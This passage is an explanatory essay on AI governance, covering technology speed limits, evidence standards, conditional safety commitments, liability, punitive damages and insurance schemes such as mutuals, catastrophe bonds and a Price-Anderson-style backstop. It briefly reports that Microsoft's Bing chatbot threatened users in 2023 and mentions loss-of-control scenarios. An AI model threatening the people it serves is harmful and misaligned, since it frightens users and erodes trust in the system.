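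In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning. They propose that the regulator cap how far a company may scale up a technology by each date, and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the project itself. A company that knows more than the regulator can still go slower, and in the model society gains when it does. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees a better result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap, which would be difficult if companies could train models secretly or abroad.

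Koh and Sanguanmoo don't claim that it is time for such a cap. They write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. The lack of harm is weak evidence about rare disasters, as is any short record without one. The knowledge gained is a better argument against the pause, which would have delayed it.

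### When AI improves quickly

Rapid progress makes it riskier to wait passively. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold in the two years a rule might take to write and enforce. By then, much of the evidence behind the rule will describe obsolete systems.

Trials also have to be quick. Suppose a better model will replace the one in the worked example after a year, and the benefits arrive evenly over that year. Each month of testing then removes a twelfth of the benefits. Even a trial that detects every harmful model is worse than immediate release if it takes more than about five months. Regulators could shorten the delay by starting tests while a model is still in training. They would also need to test again after major updates.

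Rapid AI progress can also be a reason for caution. If more capable AI could do much more damage, the ability to stop becomes more valuable, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Rapid progress therefore strengthens the case for preparing early, whichever policy a government chooses.

### How much evidence should come first?

Some politicians and researchers want strong evidence of harm before governments restrict AI. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he said that AI policy must rest on empirical evidence, but also that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The difficulty, according to Transformer, a publication about AI, is that ideally nobody will ever have evidence of such a catastrophe happening.

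*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of evidence can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need. The paper distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a labeling rule sooner.

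Their 15 proposals include registering frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblower protections and documented shutdown procedures. Without such duties, companies have reasons to keep quiet. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court.

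Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that today's demands for evidence are wrong, because researchers had already linked smoking to many deaths by 1965 and nobody has observed an AI catastrophe.

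The two sides are closer than this comparison suggests. Casper and colleagues criticize a 2024 article for asking for strong evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to undo, and for not disclosing some authors' ties to industry. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which shares many authors with the 2024 article, argues that policy should also help produce evidence, and that expert disagreement is a reason to produce it faster.

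Process rules are therefore easy to defend, although some require more than paperwork. An independent assessment, for example, takes time and requires access to valuable secrets. Regulators will also learn more from these rules about common failures than about the rarest ones, though a report of an attack that nearly succeeded could be very informative.

### Build the capacity, avoid heavy rules

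Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to prepare to regulate AI without imposing heavy rules yet. Governments would collect confidential reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, hire technical experts, test frontier models and help companies protect their model weights from theft. Winter and Bullock argue that this would hardly slow innovation. They say an abandoned US reporting rule, for example, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

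Some people want regulators to start now, mainly because hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years. They also want to avoid heavy rules, mainly because lawmakers are bad at predicting technology. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model whose base version apparently cost less than $6 million for its final training run. Correcting the threshold would have required a new law.

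Mistaken rules can last a long time. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a bad federal rule might stay in force for years after everyone recognized the problem. A useless rule that costs $2 billion a year wastes $4 billion if it is repealed after two years and $20 billion if it is repealed after ten. A decision not to regulate can be just as hard to reverse. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on most state AI laws from a budget bill. If the ban had passed, states could not have responded to new evidence until it expired or Congress acted.

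Winter and Bullock suggest letting agencies update definitions, which is faster than amending a law but gives more power to unelected officials. Legislators could also make a rule expire unless they renew it. That would remove useless rules, but a political deadlock could let a rule expire when people need it.

The weakness of this program is that information gives a government an option only if someone has the power to act on it. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. This is a serious concern, but even a well-informed agency might have to wait for Congress while the danger grew if it had no legal power to stop a release. Winter and Bullock also argue that the stakes justify spending on a measure even if there is a 95 percent chance the money is wasted. That reasoning would support almost any safety program, so it can't help a government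 choose among such programs.

Modest rules also have risks. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. If a weak safety standard applies only to the second company, the first can spend less on safety and leave the second to meet the standard. The final product can then be less safe than it would be with no rule. Suitable standards for both companies avoid this and can even benefit both. The model is theoretical, but it gives regulators a reason not to assume that a weak rule is a harmless first step.

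### Limiting the damage

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and keep functioning. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that regulators can't identify AI's risks well enough in advance to rely mainly on prevention. A rule restricting powerful AI to a few companies would also be hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build it is widespread and training costs keep falling. If a restricted model leaked, a society that had relied on the restriction would have few other defenses.

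Resilience is especially useful when nobody can estimate the chance of a disaster, because it reduces the loss whatever the cause. If better defenses halved the loss from a harmful model in the worked example to $50 billion, immediate release would be worth $7 billion instead of $4.5 billion. The trial would then have to detect at least 40 percent of harmful models, instead of 20 percent, to be worthwhile. Good defenses therefore partly replace testing, but they can do little about a loss that no one could recover from.

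Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that society has time to adapt depends on their forecast that AI will spread slowly, over decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used sepsis detection tool that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, which limits accidents. Caution offers much less protection against misuse, because an attacker with access to a capable model doesn't have to wait for institutions to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves advise governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from their forecast.

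### Commitments to act later

The capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks are conditional, or "if-then", commitments. They set in advance how a company will respond if its AI gains a dangerous ability. People who disagree about when AI will gain that ability, or whether it ever will, can still agree on the response. Such a rule imposes little burden if the ability never appears, and it is harder to evade than a vague promise to act when the evidence is strong enough.

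The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose, hypothetically, that agents become dangerous when they can complete 32-hour tasks on their own, and that safeguards take eight months to build. If task length doubles every four months, the work must start when agents can complete eight-hour tasks. A trigger at 32 hours would leave eight months without protection, unless the rule also stopped releases in the meantime.

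Such commitments also depend on tests that can detect the ability and on someone who can enforce the response. Companies can revise their commitments under competitive pressure. A law could bind every developer to the same trigger, so none would lose customers by keeping its promise. Legislators would still have to let an agency revise the trigger, or the trigger could become outdated as quickly as the threshold in SB 1047.

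## Can liability and insurance cover the largest AI losses?

Liability and insurance can probably cover everyday AI losses and some catastrophes that cost tens of billions of dollars, but not the largest disasters. Regulators don't have to choose the right precaution or trigger in advance, because a developer that must pay for any harm it causes has an incentive to find the cheapest precautions itself. This incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds the value of everything the developer owns.

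### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer can't pay more than $20 billion, so it expects to pay only $20 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society but only $10 million a year to the developer, so the developer would refuse to buy it for $30 million a year.

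How much expected harm goes unpaid depends on how heavy the tail is. Suppose the cost of each catastrophe a developer causes follows a power law between $1 billion and $10 trillion. The table shows what share of the expected harm the developer would pay for if it always paid as much as it could.

| Tail index (α) | Share paid with $20 billion in assets | Share paid with $200 billion in assets |
|---|---|---|
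| 1.5 | 86 percent | 96 percent |
| 1.1 | 51 percent | 73 percent |
| 0.7 | 12 percent | 28 percent |

Liability gives even the smaller developer most of the incentive it should have to prevent harm when α = 1.5, but when α = 0.7, a developer with ten times the assets would still leave nearly three quarters of the expected harm unpaid.

In practice, developers may pay less in damages than they could afford. Victims in the United States generally have to prove negligence, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Contracts also limit what developers owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Such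 terms don't stop other victims from suing.

### Punitive damages in smaller cases

Weil wants courts to hold AI developers strictly liable, which means developers would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The law already treats some unusually dangerous activities this way. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

Strict liability alone would not make developers able to pay damages that exceed their assets. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes adding punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) in smaller cases related to a possible catastrophe. Developers would then pay in advance for harm they could not compensate afterward.

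Suppose the weakness that could cause the $1 trillion disaster also has a 10 percent chance each year of causing a $100 million accident. The developer would never pay $980 million of the $1 billion in expected yearly harm from the disaster. Punitive damages of $9.8 billion after each smaller accident would, on average, cover that yearly shortfall. A safeguard that halved both risks would then save the developer about $505 million a year, so it would be willing to pay $30 million for it.

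This works only if smaller accidents are fairly common. If the yearly chance of one were 1 percent instead of 10 percent, the punitive damages would have to be $98 billion, which the developer could not pay either.

The law might not allow such awards, which in the example are 98 times the victims' loss. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. Trout also doubts that damages based on a related risk would make clear to developers what to fix. Courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. A jury that estimated it at 0.01 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent would award $980 million instead of $9.8 billion.

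Developers could also respond by preventing the smaller accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts this concern and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. This restriction is sensible, but it requires courts to answer another difficult technical question.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI. Weil (2024) disagrees, arguing in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main policy problem. The gap-filling role is easier to defend for the largest disasters, because they may not come with a series of smaller, related accidents.

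### How insurers pool losses

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, and more of it as their models gained dangerous abilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Insurance could cover damages that developers couldn't pay themselves, if insurers could offer enough of it.

Insurers rely on most customers not having a loss in the same year. In the earlier example, 10,000 companies each have a 1 percent yearly chance of a $5 million AI failure, so each company's expected loss is $50,000 a year.

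An insurer also needs capital for bad years. Regulators typically require enough to survive a loss expected only once in 200 years. Investors expect a return on this capital, and customers pay for it in their premiums. The table uses an 8 percent return and leaves out the insurer's other costs.

| | Independent failures | A tenth of the risk is shared | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
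| Loss expected once in 200 years | about $630 million | about $580 million | $50 billion |
| Yearly premium per company | $51,000 | $51,000 | $446,000 |

With one shared cause, the premium is nearly nine times the expected loss, and few companies would pay it. The middle column is more worrying because the $50 billion loss has a chance of only 1 in 1,000 a year, which is too rare to affect a requirement based on a 1-in-200-year loss. An insurer could follow the rule, charge an ordinary premium and still go bankrupt when the shared failure came.

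Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a smaller version, in which a badly calibrated vision system on a production line could approve a whole run of defective products and lead to thousands of identical claims.

Fat tails make pooling less effective even when losses are independent. With thin tails, an insurer with ten times as many customers needs about three times as much capital. With α = 0.7 and no upper limit on losses, it needs about 27 times as much, so adding customers makes each one more expensive to insure.

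Insurers can avoid this by limiting how much they pay on each policy. Pooling then works again, but customers or their victims bear any losses above the limit. Limits help much less when many losses share a cause, because thousands of customers may claim the full amount at once.

### What insurers offered in 2026

Many business policies cover AI losses simply because they don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent coverage. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, this coverage accounted for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026, and insurers had not priced it.

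Insurers have begun to remove this coverage. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Independent Insurance Agents & Brokers of America, reproduces the definition of generative AI, which includes any machine-learning system that can create content such as text, images or code.

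The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a customer could lose coverage if a plaintiff merely alleges that AI was involved.

By April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use the standard exclusions or their own versions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). A review of state filings found 2,369 records of such exclusions in 49 states by mid-2026. State regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests.

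These numbers don't show how many customers have lost coverage. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) said insurers were still deciding how broad their exclusions would be. The effect on coverage may not be clear until customers renew their policies.

Industry leaders disagree about how hard the problem is. Chubb's chief executive thinks insurers can handle AI liability as they handled earlier new risks (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). The head of the broker Marsh warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

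A few insurers now cover AI explicitly. Munich Re pays when an AI system's measured performance falls below an agreed level. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of coverage for AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in one copyright settlement.

The new policies may still leave out correlated losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses that begin with a failure at a model provider, because no single customer can control them. But without good technical logs, an insurer often cannot tell whether the model or the customer's setup caused the loss.

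### What private insurers could cover

The report's outlook for the future is more hopeful. It argues that coverage for companies using AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share incident data, set standards and test systems. A catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity. The report considers losses above about $50 billion almost uninsurable without government help.

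The $50 billion line is a rule of thumb, not the result of a model. The report's lead author works for AIUC, which would benefit from a larger AI insurance market.

The $50 billion line matters most if the tail is heavy. For the catastrophes in the first table, with α = 0.7, about 1 in 15 would cost more than that. Insurance that paid the first $50 billion of every loss would cover only 17 percent of the expected harm. With α = 1.5, only about 1 in 350 would cost more than $50 billion, and the same insurance would cover 91 percent.

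*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests four ways to cover more: an industry mutual, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and a government backstop.

### Mutuals, bonds and new liability rules

In an industry mutual, frontier AI developers would jointly own a nonprofit insurer and pay for each other's catastrophes. This would give them a reason to inspect each other and share the cost of safety research. If eight developers could each contribute $20 billion, the mutual could pay $160 billion toward the $1 trillion disaster. A premium based on risk would cost the developer in the first example $160 million a year. Halving the risk would save it $80 million, so the $30 million safeguard would be worth buying.

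The remaining $840 billion would still be unfunded. A single disaster might also reduce the value of every AI company just when the mutual needed their money.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes that governments require insurance only from frontier developers, and only against specific catastrophes. It prefers that developers form a mutual, an insurer they own together, under threat of being forced into a pool run by several insurers. The pool would charge much higher premiums than a mutual and probably invest less in preventing losses. Under the proposal, developers could not meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer owned by a single company, because the largest companies would then be insuring themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives.

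Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from investors, who put the full amount of coverage in a trust. The investors receive above-market interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Holding the full amount in trust ensures the money is there, but it also makes the bonds expensive. Covering a $1 trillion loss would require $1 trillion in trust. In the cyber insurance market, such bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of coverage.

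Bond prices would give only a rough upper limit on the risk of an AI disaster, though some supporters hope they would reveal the risk itself. If investors accepted 6 percentage points of extra interest for a bond that a disaster would wipe out, they would probably think the yearly chance was below 6 percent. The price would not show how far below, because part of the extra interest is a reward for taking risk. Investors also know much less than developers about what the models can do.

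Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a special liability regime in which frontier developers would be strictly liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would have to carry insurance, victims could sue only the developer, and the law would cap the developer's total liability. Insurers could then concentrate on the technology instead of predicting whom a court would hold liable.

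A limit on liability makes the risk easier to insure but leaves more of the largest harms uncompensated. One variation would make the rest of the industry pay what the responsible company could not. Limits on punitive damages would help insurers but conflict with Weil's plan to expand those damages.

### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

The main precedent for a government backstop is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private insurers would not cover nuclear power at a price that utilities could pay. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the US nuclear regulator, describes three layers:

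| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount available |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Next | Owners of all 95 reactors in the program | up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Any remainder | Congress decides | no fixed amount |

With a 5 percent surcharge on reactor owners, the first two layers can provide a total of about $16.3 billion. Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). They must give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation, and in return the law limits what they owe.

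No accident has gone beyond the first layer, so the larger layers are untested. The most expensive accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in payments. Japan's Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar US accident would be $47.8 billion, so Congress would have to fund the rest or leave victims without full compensation.

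Supporters say the system gives victims a reliable source of money at little cost to taxpayers. Critics call it an unjustified subsidy, because reactor owners don't pay the full cost of the worst possible accidents.

An AI version would need larger contributions because there are far fewer developers than reactors. Eight developers paying $158 million each would raise only about $1.3 billion. To match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, each would have to promise about $1.9 billion, which the $20 billion developer could afford.

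It would also be harder to decide when a backstop applied for AI than for nuclear power. CSIS notes that reactor locations are known and that one federal agency monitors them. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies in different industries, with no shared regulator. The nuclear comparison works better for a single attack or loss of control that investigators can trace to one developer.

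### Terrorism insurance and moral hazard

Many insurers covered terrorism without pricing it until the September 11 attacks, then suddenly excluded it. Borrowers could no longer meet their lenders' insurance requirements, which grounded commercial flights and stopped major construction projects. The federal government stepped in, and in 2002 Congress created the terrorism insurance program described earlier. Britain had set up a similar scheme, Pool Re, in 1993 after bombings by the Irish Republican Army.

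The drawback of a backstop is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the US terrorism program a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has created moral hazard. Under Price-Anderson, by contrast, the nuclear industry pays about $15 billion before any public money is involved.

A free government backstop for losses above $20 billion would hardly change the incentives of the developer in the first example, because the developer could not pay those losses anyway. But its customers and lenders might worry less about safety if they expected the government to compensate them. A lower threshold would also weaken the developer's own incentive. If the government paid everything above $5 billion, the developer's expected payment would fall from $20 million a year to $5 million.

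Moral hazard would remain even if governments refused to create a backstop. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* argues that governments cannot credibly promise to leave disaster victims or a vital industry without help. Developers can therefore already expect some public rescue without paying for it.

With a formal backstop, the government could charge developers for the coverage and require better security or more openness. A fee of $980 million a year would make the developer in the example pay for all its expected harm, and charging less for lower risk would reward developers for adding safeguards. But setting the fee would require the same unreliable probability estimate that makes other policies difficult. Trout adds that a government agency would struggle to learn as much about the risk as the developers it insured.

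Going without a backstop could also be expensive. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars in lost output over five years if insurers withdrew and companies stopped adopting AI. This estimate is rough because it draws on studies of hypothetical cyberattacks.

The case is strongest for a government backstop that covers only losses beyond what a large layer of private money can pay, charges developers for coverage and sets safety conditions. Congress would do better to design it before a disaster than in the months after one. A free and unconditional backstop is much harder to defend, because taxpayers would take on the risk without safety measures in return.

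The government should not leave those safety conditions entirely to insurers. Fire insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the hazards of electrical equipment, and its standards later became part of building codes. Cyber insurers have a worse record. A 2025 study by Schwarcz and Wolff, discussed by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed on price, enforced security requirements inconsistently and paid ransoms that may have financed more attacks.

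### Harm that leaves no one to pay

If AI killed everyone, compensation would be impossible because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Putting a money value on everyone's life may help a government decide how much to spend on prevention, but no insurer or government could pay that sum. A disaster that people survived could also destroy the investments and institutions that insurers rely on to pay claims.

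*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insuring smaller risks related to extinction might still encourage caution beforehand, and Weil intends punitive damages to do the same. But if the first serious failure caused extinction, there would be no earlier case for a court to punish and no claim for an insurer to learn from. Someone planning a mass attack is also unlikely to care about being sued. Governments have to reduce these dangers with other tools, such as the safety tests and release limits discussed earlier.
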